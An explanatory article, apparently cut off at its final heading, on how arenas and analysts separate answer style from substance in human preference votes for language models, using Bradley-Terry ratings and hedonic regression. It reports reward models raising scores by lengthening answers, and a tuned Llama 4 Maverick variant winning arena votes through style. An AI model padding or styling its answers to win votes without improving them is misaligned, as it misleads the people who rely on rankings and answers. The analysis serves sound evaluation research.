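# Separating style from substance in human preference data

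## What a preference vote records, and why style is a problem

Human preference data record which of two AI answers a person liked better. Developers use these data to rank and train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who compare answers respond to length, formatting and tone as well as to correctness and usefulness. Analysts therefore try to estimate and remove the part of a preference associated with presentation, mostly with regression methods.

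Suppose a person asks which river is the longest in France. One answer reads "The Loire, at about 1,000 kilometres." The other wrongly names the Seine, and has a heading, a bulleted list of five rivers with their names in bold, a paragraph on vineyards and a cheerful closing line. A person who has to ask probably doesn't know that the first answer is right, and may well vote for the second. The database then records the vote as a win for the model that named the Seine.

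A pairwise preference records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a public release of about 140,000 such votes from 2025. Each row contains the names of the two models, the full conversations, the result (a win for either model, a tie, or "both bad"), and some counts of length and formatting. The listed fields don't include a reason for the vote. The person in the example may have missed the error, valued the facts about the other rivers, or taken the tidy layout as a sign of care, and the row would be the same in each case.

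Many of these votes come from arenas, public sites where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The best known, Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A user types any prompt, reads two answers side by side and picks one before seeing which models wrote them. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. By mid-2026 the site had gathered more than 82 million votes, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena run by the French government, which had collected over 250,000 votes by February 2026, mostly on conversations in French. Its voters are unpaid volunteers who need no account. AI companies also pay raters to compare answers, usually with written instructions about what to look for, which arena voters do not get.

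The votes have two main uses, ranking models and training them. Training most often involves a reward model, which learns from the votes to score any answer. The developer then trains a language model to write answers that score highly. Termignon and colleagues intend their French data for both uses. If voters favour long answers for their length alone, the ranking will favour wordy models and the training will produce more of them.

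### From votes to scores

A list of wins and losses is not yet a ranking, since some models meet stronger opponents than others. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model one number for its strength, written β, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The formula gives a probability of one half when the two models are equally strong, and the probability approaches one as A's lead grows. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimate the strengths with logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Each vote is a row in the data and each model is a column. The row holds +1 for the model on the left of the screen, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others, and the outcome is 1 if the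 left-hand model won. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Reward models usually learn from the same formula, with the score of an individual answer in place of the strength of a model.

The difference β_A − β_B is a log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 60% win rate means odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, here 0.405. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, and statisticians call the multiplier an odds ratio. The same coefficient can change the win rate by different amounts, depending on the starting win rate. An advantage of 0.405, which is an odds ratio of 1.5, lifts an evenly matched model from 50% to 60%, but it lifts a model that already wins two times in three only to 75%, because the odds go from 2 to 3.

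Arenas publish ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. One unit of log-odds therefore equals 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 points. A 60% win rate is 0.405 in log-odds, which gives a lead of 0.405 × 174, or about 70 points.

| Win rate | Odds | Log-odds | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.201 | 35 |
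| 60% | 1.50 | 0.405 | 70 |
| 75% | 3.00 | 1.099 | 191 |
| 91% | 10.00 | 2.303 | 400 |

(The last win rate is ten elevenths, rounded.) Leads add up, so if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model puts A about 140 points above C and predicts that A will win 69% of comparisons between them, even if they have never been compared directly.

Gaps near the top of a ranking are small on this scale. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank* that uses votes from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is ninth with 1,067. That 57-point gap corresponds to a predicted win rate of 58% for Gemini. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, because adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. An analyst has to set one model's score to an arbitrary value and measure the others from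 it, so two rankings that use different reference values can give the same model very different scores.

If each model has a single strength score, that score reflects whatever wins votes, including things that have nothing to do with the answers. When Arena began to collect votes inside ordinary chats, it found that users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena corrected for this in May 2026 by adding a column to the regression for each bias, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Style adjustment, which arenas call style control, uses the same method for length and formatting.

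### Style, substance and the border between them

Style here means how an answer is presented, such as its length, tone and markdown (the simple markup that chat windows turn into headings, bold type and bullet points). Substance is what the answer gives the user apart from presentation, including whether it is correct, complete and relevant to the question. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary models. Model A is good at code and gets its facts right but writes tersely, while Model B is weaker on correctness but writes long, flowery answers with polished markdown. They want to know how much of each model's score comes from style and how much from substance.

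Analysts choose which features to count as style, and their lists differ. Li and colleagues began in August 2024 with length, headings, bold type and lists. Arena added emoji and tone in April 2025. Scale AI, a data company that runs its own comparison service, also counts the time an answer takes to load (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). Loading time is not a property of the text, but the slower answer tended to do better once the regression included the other features. Scale AI guesses that users interpret the wait as a sign of careful thinking.

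People disagree about where style ends and substance begins because many features belong to both. A worked explanation makes the answer to a reasoning problem longer, but it may also make it better, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Numbered steps are decorative in a reply about French rivers but nearly essential in instructions for assembling a bed. Tone can also be part of the substance. Arena found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and traced this to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user has asked for an insult. An adjustment that treats the hostility as only style would penalize a model for doing what the user wanted.

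There is also a case for leaving style in. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary draft by the economist El Hadi Caoui (2025), treats arena votes as evidence of consumer demand and finds that users' tastes differ mainly over features such as readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. Those features are part of the product for someone predicting which chatbot people will choose, who therefore needs a ranking that includes them. Someone choosing a model to check contracts has more reason to exclude them, and neither choice is a statistical mistake.

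### Evidence that votes favour length

Researchers noticed that length influenced training before its effect on rankings became a public dispute. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported, in *A Long Way to Go*, that reward-model training had raised scores largely by making answers longer, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement. Li and colleagues took up the subject because the arena ranked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, very high and Anthropic's Claude models lower than users' experience suggested. After they added length and markdown to the regression, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

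In Scale AI's data, an answer 2,000 tokens (perhaps 1,500 English words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Users could also declare a tie, which would account for most of the remaining 13%. If each tie counts as half a win, the longer answer gets between 73% and 74% of the votes, a lead of roughly 177 rating points. That is more than the gap of about 120 points between the highest and lowest of the thirteen models in Scale AI's first published ranking.

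That comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because longer answers may be more complete and the models that write them may be stronger in other ways. Tone raises the same difficulty. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a lead of 100 points, but warned that a cheerful tone may correlate with quality. Still, if even a fraction of these gaps reflects a taste for presentation, a developer could move a model up several places in the ranking without making it more accurate.

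### Llama 4 Maverick in the arena

In April 2025, Meta entered a model in LMArena that was built for that leaderboard. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced the release of the Llama 4 family on 5 April, advertised an LMArena score of 1,417 for Maverick, one of the two models on offer. The same sentence attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that anyone could download.

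Testers soon reported that Maverick did much better in the arena than elsewhere. The experimental version stood second in the raw ranking and fifth, with 1,307 points, in the style-adjusted one, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). (The 110 points between 1,417 and 1,307 do not measure the effect of style on Maverick. The scores of its rivals moved as well, and only the gaps within one ranking carry meaning.)

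LMArena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The published comparisons showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the downloadable Maverick, and by 12 April that version ranked 32nd. The Decoder does not specify whether this was a raw or an adjusted rank.

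heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the arena did not specifically forbid customized versions and that the name of Meta's entry included "Experimental", although nothing told readers that the result did not apply to the public model. Meta told reporters that it tries out many variants. A few weeks later, in a podcast interview that Willison (2025) excerpted, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that would come out near the top and said that the released model had no such tuning. He offered this as a reason to distrust the benchmark.

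Controlling for length and markdown lowered the experimental model by three places, while the downloadable model ranked about thirty places below it. If the adjustment had removed everything the tuning added, the two versions should have ranked close together. They didn't, probably in part because the first list of style features was too short, since Arena reported that also controlling for emoji and tone lowered the experimental Maverick's rank. The tuning may also have improved the answers in ways that users were right to reward. The Decoder notes that the scores of neighbouring models often differ very little, so the ranks exaggerate the gap.

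Arena has since tightened its rules. The 30 April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a company that wants a ranking for a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. This closes the gap that Meta used, but the incentive remains, because a company can give the model it releases to everyone the same long, cheerful, emoji-filled style. In reply to critics of its testing of unreleased models, Arena has argued that any sizeable gain in score has to come from substantial improvements to the model. That is true if an improvement is anything that wins more votes, but then a change in style alone could count as one.

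## How economists price the attributes of a product

To tell a gain in substance from a gain in style, an analyst has to estimate how much each feature of an answer adds to its chance of winning. Economists have long used hedonic regression for a similar problem. If a car maker raises a car's price in the same year that it fits a larger engine, part of the increase pays for the engine, and a statistician measuring inflation needs to know how much. Hedonic regression estimates a price for each attribute by comparing the prices of many versions of a product with different attributes. Style adjustment has nearly the same form, and several of its difficulties first appeared in work on cars and houses.

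### A house as a bundle of attributes

Houses are sold whole, but their prices contain information about what floor space and a garden are each worth. As an imaginary example, four houses sell on the same street in the same month.

| House | Floor area | Garden | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 m² | no | €200,000 |
| B | 100 m² | no | €240,000 |
| C | 80 m² | yes | €230,000 |
| D | 120 m² | yes | €310,000 |

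A and B differ only in size, so 20 extra square metres cost €40,000, or €2,000 each. A and C differ only in the garden, which costs €30,000. One equation fits all four sales, with "garden" equal to 1 if there is one and 0 if not:

price = 40,000 + 2,000 × area + 30,000 × garden

The 2,000 and the 30,000 are implicit prices. Real sales don't fit this neatly, so the analyst uses regression to find the coefficients that bring the predicted prices as close as possible to the actual ones. If a fifth house with 110 m² and a garden sells for €305,000 but the equation predicts €290,000, €15,000 is unexplained. The buyer may have overpaid, or the house may have a river view that isn't in the table.

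The economic theory behind this comes from Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966), in which consumers value goods only for their characteristics, and each good supplies those characteristics in fixed proportions. A buyer who likes one house's kitchen and another's garden has to choose between the two houses. Arena voters likewise have to choose between whole answers, even if they prefer the facts in one and the layout of the other.

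### Cars and the cost of living

The method predates its theory and takes its name from Court's *Hedonic Price Indexes With Automotive Examples*, a 1939 paper from the US car makers' trade association. The official price index for one leading make rose 45% between 1925 and 1935. Over the same decade, the list prices of comparable body types fell by 9% to 16%, while the car went from 20 to 90 horsepower and gained more than $100 worth of equipment that had previously cost extra. The index was wrong because it matched cars by brand name, regardless of what the maker sold under that name.

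Court starts with two cars that are identical except for the engine. If one has 20 more horsepower and costs $30 more, each extra horsepower costs the customer $1.50. To cover the whole market, Court proposes a regression on cars from two different years, with a column for each specification and another for the year. The coefficient on the year is the change in price for a car whose specifications stayed the same. In a simplified version with weight as the only specification, the price doubled with each additional 1,000 pounds, and a car of a given weight became about 45% cheaper between 1925 and 1935.

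Two decades later, Griliches (1961), in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles*, applied the idea to American four-door sedans from 1937 to 1960. He used the logarithm of price, so each coefficient is roughly a percentage change in price. Among 1960 models, an extra 10 horsepower was associated with a 1.2% higher price, and an extra 100 pounds of weight with a 1.4% higher price. The average list price in his sample rose 18.7% between 1954 and 1960, but with specifications held constant it rose only 2.3%, which he could not distinguish from zero.

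Some of his coefficients are easy to misread. Cars with power steering as standard equipment cost 22% more than otherwise comparable cars, but power steering was not worth anything like that much. It was standard mainly on luxury cars, and the coefficient picked up the rest of the luxury. A V-8 engine went with a price about 4% lower, even though choosing one added about $100 to the bill. The regression already held horsepower constant, and a V-8 was a cheaper way to reach high horsepower. (The V-8 estimates were imprecise, but their sign was consistently negative.)

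Both cases have counterparts in preference data. Bold headings may appear alongside careful work, as power steering came with leather seats. And if the regression includes length, the coefficient on bulleted lists is based on comparing answers with the same number of words, so it leaves out any effect a list has by making an answer longer.

### What an implicit price can mean

An analyst can use the same fitted equation to predict prices, compare products like for like, or find out what buyers would pay for an attribute. Each use needs stronger assumptions than the one before.

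Predicting prices requires the fewest assumptions. In *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021) model a product's price as a function of its attributes plus an error that averages zero for any given set of attributes. They used neural networks to process the descriptions and photographs of clothes on Amazon, and the resulting model accounted for 80% to 90% of the variation in the prices of products outside its training data. The networks turn each garment into a few hundred numbers that don't correspond to named attributes, so the model doesn't give an implicit price for a feature such as a sleeve. This doesn't matter for prediction, as long as the new products come from much the same market as the old ones.

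A like-for-like comparison also requires measuring the attributes that differ between the things compared, which is hard in fashion. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Heterogeneous Consumer Aesthetics in Fast Fashion*, Rawat (2026) built price indices from millions of H&M purchases, using product images as well as the usual labels. Over two years, these indices diverged by about 9.9 percentage points from an index based on matching items. Rawat attributes the gap to changes in the clothes that the retailer's categories do not capture.

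This kind of comparison works even if buyers are wrong about quality. Griliches imagines garments that sell for 5% more with one union label and 15% more with three, although laboratory tests find no difference in quality. A statistician should still predict a premium of about 10% for a garment with two labels, because the aim is to estimate what it would have sold for, not whether customers are wise to pay that much. A style coefficient has the same limitation. It can show that headings are associated with more votes, but not whether they help anyone understand the answer.

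To treat an implicit price as what a buyer would pay, the analyst needs a theory of the market, which Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, supplied. Buyers face a price curve, written p(z), that gives the price of every available bundle of attributes z. The curve may bend, because buyers can't take bundles apart and recombine them. (Two six-foot cars, as he points out, are no substitute for one twelve-foot car, since nobody can drive both at once.) Each buyer moves along the curve until a little more of an attribute is worth exactly what it costs:

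∂p/∂zᵢ = (∂U/∂zᵢ) / (∂U/∂x)

Here U is the buyer's satisfaction, zᵢ is the amount of one attribute and x is the money left for everything else. The left-hand side is the attribute's implicit price, and the right-hand side is the money the buyer would give up for slightly more of it. Sellers add to an attribute until the extra revenue just covers the extra cost. In equilibrium each buyer's curve touches a seller's curve at the bundle they trade, and the market price curve runs through all these points.

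So the buyer of house B values one more square metre at about €2,000. We cannot infer from this what the same buyer would pay for another thirty square metres, or what someone in a smaller house would pay for B. A house either has a garden or lacks one, so the garden's price gives only a bound on its value to each buyer. The buyer of C values it at €30,000 or more, and the buyer of A, who could have bought C, values it at €30,000 or less. Rosen concludes that hedonic prices contain less information than people commonly suppose. They trace out demand only if all buyers are alike, and sellers' costs only if all sellers are alike.

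Estimating even the average marginal value requires further assumptions when buyers can see attributes that the analyst can't. Bajari and colleagues show that the slope of the regression equals average marginal willingness to pay if, for instance, the recorded attributes are independent of the unrecorded ones. The result holds only for the current market, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if every seller changed its products.

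### From prices to votes

Now suppose that every AI answer has an overall appeal to voters, made up of a constant for the model that wrote it and a contribution from its style. That is a hedonic equation with appeal in place of price. Nobody observes the appeal of an answer, but the Bradley-Terry model takes the log-odds of a win to be the difference in appeal between the two answers. With one style attribute z, such as length, and a coefficient γ, this gives:

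log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ × (z_A − z_B)

| Regression on prices | Regression on votes |
|---|---|
| Product | Answer |
| Price, or its logarithm | Log-odds of winning |
| Attributes of the product | Differences in style between the two answers |
| Brand effect | Model coefficient |
| Implicit price | Style coefficient |

A brand effect is a separate constant for each manufacturer. It captures what buyers pay for the name, plus anything else the manufacturer's products share that the analyst left out. Arena voters don't see model names, so a model's coefficient doesn't reflect reputation. It does capture every unrecorded trait that the model's answers share, including accuracy and any charm or wit that the list of style attributes misses.

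In preference data, implicit prices are measured in rating points instead of money. If γ were 0.25 for every 500 words and two models were equally strong, an answer 500 words longer than its rival would win 56% of the time. The implicit price of those 500 words would be 0.25 × 174, or about 43 points.

Li and colleagues presented their adjustment for the arena as standard regression practice and did not derive it from hedonic pricing, but the two methods are similar enough in form that hedonic pricing helps show how to interpret an arena's regression. Economists who study house prices often want the implicit prices themselves. The operators of an arena want the model coefficients, and estimate the style coefficients only to hold style constant, much as Court estimated the price of horsepower to isolate the coefficient on the year. An adjusted ranking is therefore a like-for-like comparison.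 It doesn't require knowing how much people value a heading, but it does depend on measuring the right attributes.

### Troubles that carry over

The most serious problem is quality that people can see but the analyst hasn't measured. If the table of houses had no column for gardens, a regression on area alone would estimate the price of a square metre at about €2,270 instead of €2,000, because larger houses more often have gardens. The regression would still fit well, and its output wouldn't show the mistake. In the same way, the coefficient on an answer's length can be inflated if completeness isn't measured.

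Unrecorded quality can hide an effect altogether. Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, plot prices against a measure of sales for 9,212 toy cars on Amazon and find almost no relationship, with a best estimate that is slightly positive. Raising a toy car's price surely doesn't help to sell it, but a well-known brand or a television character both increases sales and lets the seller charge more. Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes accounted for this problem in their 1995 study of the American car market by giving every car a quality that buyers and manufacturers know about but the data don't record. Ignoring that quality makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

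Court noticed that an attribute can have a positive price even when people dislike it. Heavier cars cost more, but weight itself is a disadvantage, so its coefficient would be negative in a complete analysis. The length of an AI answer may be similar. Voters may favour long answers for the extra information but resent the extra reading. The coefficient on length would then be positive in a regression that doesn't control for the amount of information and negative in one that does.

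Buyers also choose their own place on the price curve. Rosen proposed to recover demand in two steps, first estimating the price curve and then relating its slope at each buyer's chosen point to the amount bought and to buyer characteristics such as income and age. Timothy Bartik and Dennis Epple showed separately in 1987 why the second step misleads. Someone with an unusually strong taste for space buys a bigger house, and that choice also determines the slope, which is the price of another square metre. The slope and the amount bought therefore both depend on a taste that is missing from the data.

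In an arena the site picks the two models, which removes much of this problem, but users still write the prompts. A person who enjoys long explanations asks open questions, to which one model may reply with 300 words and another with 1,500. A person who wants the date of an event gets two short answers. The style coefficient for length then depends mostly on the first person's tastes, because only that person's votes involve large differences in length.

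Tastes also change. In a reply published with Court's paper, the economist Louis Bean objected that a driver in 1939 expected more than a driver in 1919, and so might get no more satisfaction from a much better car. Implicit prices change too. In Griliches's regressions, 10 more horsepower went with an 8.7% higher price in 1937 but only a 1.2% higher one in 1960. Users who liked emoji in 2024 may be tired of them by now, and a style coefficient estimated from several years of votes would average their old and new preferences.

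### Where the parallel fails

A style coefficient cannot measure willingness to pay, because voters spend no money. A buyer who pays €30,000 for a garden gives up other things worth €30,000, but a voter who prefers the answer with more headings gives up only the other answer.

Log-odds are also a less stable unit than money. A euro is the same size for every buyer, but log-odds depend on how consistently people vote. If half the voters began to click at random, all the coefficients would shrink towards zero, even though the other half's tastes had not changed. A smaller coefficient for length on one site than on another may therefore only mean that its voters are less careful. It is safer to compare the ratio between two coefficients on one site with the same ratio on the other.

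The other large difference is what an attribute costs to produce. In Rosen's market, more horsepower costs a car maker money, which limits how much of it the maker supplies. A language model can add headings and a warm tone for almost nothing, though extra length does use some computing power. A developer who cares only about votes should keep adding style until more of it wins no more votes. If every developer did so, the measured coefficient would be close to zero even if voters strongly preferred a well-formatted answer to a plain one, because all the answers would already have as much formatting as voters wanted. The size of a style coefficient therefore depends partly on how much style developers have already added. In Scale AI's data, much longer answers still won far more often than they lost, so either developers had not yet made answers as long as voters wanted or length was a proxy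 for something else.

### A direct test of what people pay for

In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) asked 117 American adults who had used AI before to bid for AI models. The participants read answers from four anonymous models (Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4.1, Claude 4.5 Opus and ChatGPT 5.1) to three prompts: a beginner's explanation of opportunity cost, an email asking a manager for a meeting, and advice on choosing between two holidays. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Karim averaged the ratings for prose quality and originality into an aesthetic index, and those for clarity, tone and conciseness into a functional one.

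Each participant then chose a model and bid up to $15 for premium access to it. The procedure, called a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, is meant to encourage participants to bid what access is worth to them. The experimenter draws a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much buys at that price rather than at their own bid. Participants therefore risk missing a bargain if they bid too low and overpaying if they bid too high.

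In a hedonic regression of the bids on the two indices, each additional point of aesthetic quality was associated with a bid $0.517 higher. This estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero (standard error $0.650, p = 0.428). Karim concludes that users treat good writing as a basic expectation and do not pay extra for it.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −$0.76 to $1.79, and the upper end is more than a quarter of the average bid of $6.70. The coefficient on the functional index was also imprecise, at −$0.329 with a standard error of $0.674. Taken at face value, it would mean that people would not pay for clarity either, which is hard to believe. The two indices had a correlation of 0.743, since participants who liked an answer tended to rate it highly on everything, and 117 bids are too few to separate their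 effects. Karim tries to solve this by first removing from the aesthetic index whatever the functional index can predict, and is reassured that the coefficient is again exactly $0.517. But the algebra of regression guarantees that result, so the second calculation adds no evidence.

A few subgroups did show a premium. Among participants who chose ChatGPT, each extra point of aesthetic quality was associated with a $3.77 premium (p = 0.024), but this subgroup had only about 20 people, and Karim tested several subgroups.

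The bids are also in doubt because, although participants learned how the auction worked, nobody paid the random price or received access based on a bid. Without a real payment, a bid is close to another rating, on a scale from 0 to 15. Karim acknowledges that the bids are at best weakly incentivized and that this may have pushed the estimate towards zero.

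## Deciding what counts as style and measuring it

A regression can control only for features that the analyst has listed and measured. Which features belong on the list depends on exactly what the analyst wants to estimate. This could be which answer people prefer as written, which they would prefer if both had the same length and formatting, or which serves them better.

### One pair of answers, three results

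Suppose a user asks what internal temperature makes roast chicken safe to eat. Answer A gives the correct figure, 74°C, in one plain sentence. Answer B gives 63°C, which is common advice for a beef steak, and surrounds it with 300 words of headings, bold tips and notes on resting the meat. Of 100 voters, 70 choose B. An editor then cuts B to one plain sentence that differs from A only in the number. Most of the voters don't know the right temperature, and the vote is now 50 to 50.

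So B wins as written and ties with A at equal length and formatting, but A serves the user better because B could make someone ill. Cutting the formatting removed a reason to choose B without giving voters a reason to choose A. A raw ranking estimates what people prefer as written, and an adjusted ranking estimates what they would prefer at equal length and formatting. An analyst needs evidence from outside the votes, such as a fact check, to find out which answer serves people better. Evaluators made a similar choice in *Style Over Substance* (2025), where they rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

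"Equal length" also needs a definition, because the editor could have expanded A to 300 words instead of cutting B. The longer A might have explained why poultry needs more heat than beef, and won over some voters. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge (a language model that stands in for a human voter) compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. An arena has no fixed baseline, so its adjusted ranking describes how models would compare if the two answers were the same length, whatever that length is.

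### Confounder or mediator

Analysts who adjust for style disagree about what to call it. A confounder affects both the style of an answer and the vote, and so distorts the estimated effect of style. For example, a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. If a model tends to write long answers and voters choose them for their length, length is a mediator between the model and the vote.

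LMSYS, the research group that founded the arena, introduced its adjustment in the post *Does style matter?* (2024). There, Li and colleagues treat length and formatting as confounders, though they concede that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Scale AI and *MedArena* (2026), which describes an arena for clinicians, also use the term "confounder". Dubois and colleagues regard length as an undesirable mediator, though they sometimes call it a confounder.

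Answer length is better called a mediator than a confounder if the question is how much the choice of model affects the vote. When an arena picks the models at random, a user's tastes can't influence which model answers, and the length of the answer comes afterwards and depends on the model. But users sometimes choose the models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from the French government's arena, and in 19% of them users had picked the two models themselves. Someone who picks two chatty models may also enjoy chatty answers, and that taste is a confounder.

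Calling style a confounder makes more sense if the question is how strongly substance affects the vote. Training shapes both how accurate a model is and how much it writes, so accuracy and length may be correlated across models even if neither causes the other. An analyst who wants to estimate the effect of accuracy alone then has to hold length constant.

Calling style a confounder implies that the raw ranking is wrong and the adjustment corrects it. Calling it a mediator implies that the raw ranking is a sound estimate of which responses people prefer as written, and that the adjusted ranking estimates something else. Treating style as an undesirable mediator is a judgement about which ways of winning should count, and collecting more votes can't settle it.

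The something else is called a controlled direct effect. Let W(m, d) be the probability that model m beats a certain rival when its answer is d tokens longer than the rival's. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Left to itself, model m writes answers that are d_m tokens longer, and another model, b, writes answers that are d_b tokens longer. Replacing b with m then has two effects:

total effect = W(m, d_m) − W(b, d_b)

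controlled direct effect = W(m, d) − W(b, d), with the same d for both models

Suppose b writes answers as long as the rival's and wins 50% of the time, while m writes answers 300 tokens longer and wins 60%. If m would win only 53% at the rival's length, the total effect is 10 percentage points and the controlled direct effect at d = 0 is 3 points. The other 7 points come from length. Dubois and colleagues estimate the direct effect by fitting a regression and then setting its length term to zero.

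The direct effect is harder to estimate than the total effect. Random pairing makes the raw comparison between m and b fair, but nobody assigns lengths at random. To estimate W(m, 0), an analyst has to account for everything that affects both the length of an answer and the vote. LMSYS acknowledges that its adjustment does not do this. An arena that switches from the raw to the adjusted ranking therefore replaces a fairly reliable estimate of the total effect with a less reliable estimate of the direct effect.

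### Whether presentation is part of quality

Some formatting helps readers. The best evidence comes from education research on "signalling", which means highlighting the important parts of learning material or making its organization visible. Schneider and colleagues combined 103 studies with 12,201 participants in a 2018 meta-analysis, which Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018) summarizes for teachers. Signalling improved memory of the material by 0.53 standard deviations on average, so about 70% of the learners who had it remembered more than the average learner who did not. It improved the ability to apply the material to new problems by 0.33 standard deviations. For headings, bold words and similar aids in written text, the gains were 0.71 for memory and 0.35 for application.

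These studies measured learning, and learners spent more time on material with signals, so the results don't show that headings help people find things faster. The gain in mathematics was close to zero. As Zilinskas and colleagues point out, the participants were also studying teaching material, not choosing between two answers. A chatbot may use bold much less selectively than a worksheet designer, who highlights what matters. The meta-analysis makes it implausible that all formatting is decoration, but it can't show how much of a chatbot's formatting is useful.

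The French votes contain some evidence that formatting makes answers more useful and some that voters just like how it looks. A difference of one standard deviation in the use of code blocks went with 13.1% higher odds of winning in coding tasks, but 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks. Voters who just liked the look of formatting would not have reacted so differently. (Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts into tasks with untested keyword rules, and describe these estimates as exploratory.) The results for bold text point the other way. Bold text went with 30.1% higher odds when people voted after a single question, but only 7.4% higher odds after a longer conversation. If it made answers easier to use, that benefit should have lasted. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that voters rely on visible structure when they know little else about the two models. But users decide whether to continue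 a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Length can be a sign of completeness. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs generated at deliberately different levels of quality. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the human comparisons, so always picking the longer output would have been far more accurate than the actual raters, who picked the better one 66.9% of the time. In data like these, adjusting for length would also remove most of the difference in quality.

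The main reply is that a ranking should not reward padding. Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a developer could exploit AlpacaEval by adding an instruction about length to the prompt. A version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, moving it past Mixtral, an open model with 18.3%. The detailed answers may have been somewhat more useful, but rewording the prompt does not change the model itself and should hardly move it past its competitors. The judge in this test was a language model, and Dubois and colleagues think people would be harder to exploit this way.

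They also warn that a feature may predict quality at first and stop doing so once developers optimize for it. In *JudgmentBench*, length and quality were correlated, but a developer who knows that length wins votes can make responses longer without making them better. *From Lists to Emojis* describes the same weakness in lists, links, bold text and emoji, which can raise a model's ranking in both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena.

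The two arguments are compatible, since length can be a fair sign of quality in existing data and still be a bad thing to reward. An analyst who adjusts for length accepts losing some real quality to weaken the incentive to pad, and cannot tell from the votes how much is lost. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings and stating what the adjustment removes. They also estimate one ranking adjusted for formatting alone and another adjusted for length too, because length is more likely than formatting to reflect completeness. The right choice may also depend on the task. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and made the unadjusted ranking the default for search while it investigated.

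### Choosing and counting features

Some lists of style features include features that many people would call substance. *MedArena* controls for whether an answer contains citations, although a doctor may prefer an answer with citations because it can be checked. *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) measures nine features of language style, including friendliness, figurative language and "information richness". Richness had the strongest association with votes in both datasets from Chatbot Arena, where more of it was associated with 88.6% and 68.3% higher odds of winning. It had no significant association in a third dataset. Holding richness constant would mean comparing models as if they all offered the same amount of information. That wasn't a problem for Chevi and colleagues, who were studying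 what users like, but a ranking that controlled for all nine features would leave out much of what people want from an answer. Some researchers let a program find the attributes instead of listing them, but they still have to decide whether each one is style or substance.

The method of counting style features can affect a model's adjusted score. Arenas mostly measure length in tokens, while *MedArena* counts characters. A program can count formatting by searching the text for markdown symbols. Zilinskas and colleagues count a heading when a line starts with one to six # signs followed by a space. *MedArena* counts every # sign, so it counts a third-level heading (###) as three headings. It finds list items by searching for a dash or an asterisk followed by a space, which misses numbered lists. If a model often uses numbered lists, any votes it gains from them would therefore still count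 toward its adjusted score. Scale AI avoids most of these errors by counting the elements recognized by a markdown parser, the program that turns the symbols into headings and bullets.

A model's formatting also depends on how a site obtains its answers. Scale AI used unedited output from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and this output often lacked markdown. o3 ranked ninth of thirteen models without adjustment and fifth after controlling for markdown alone.

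### Only what the voter saw

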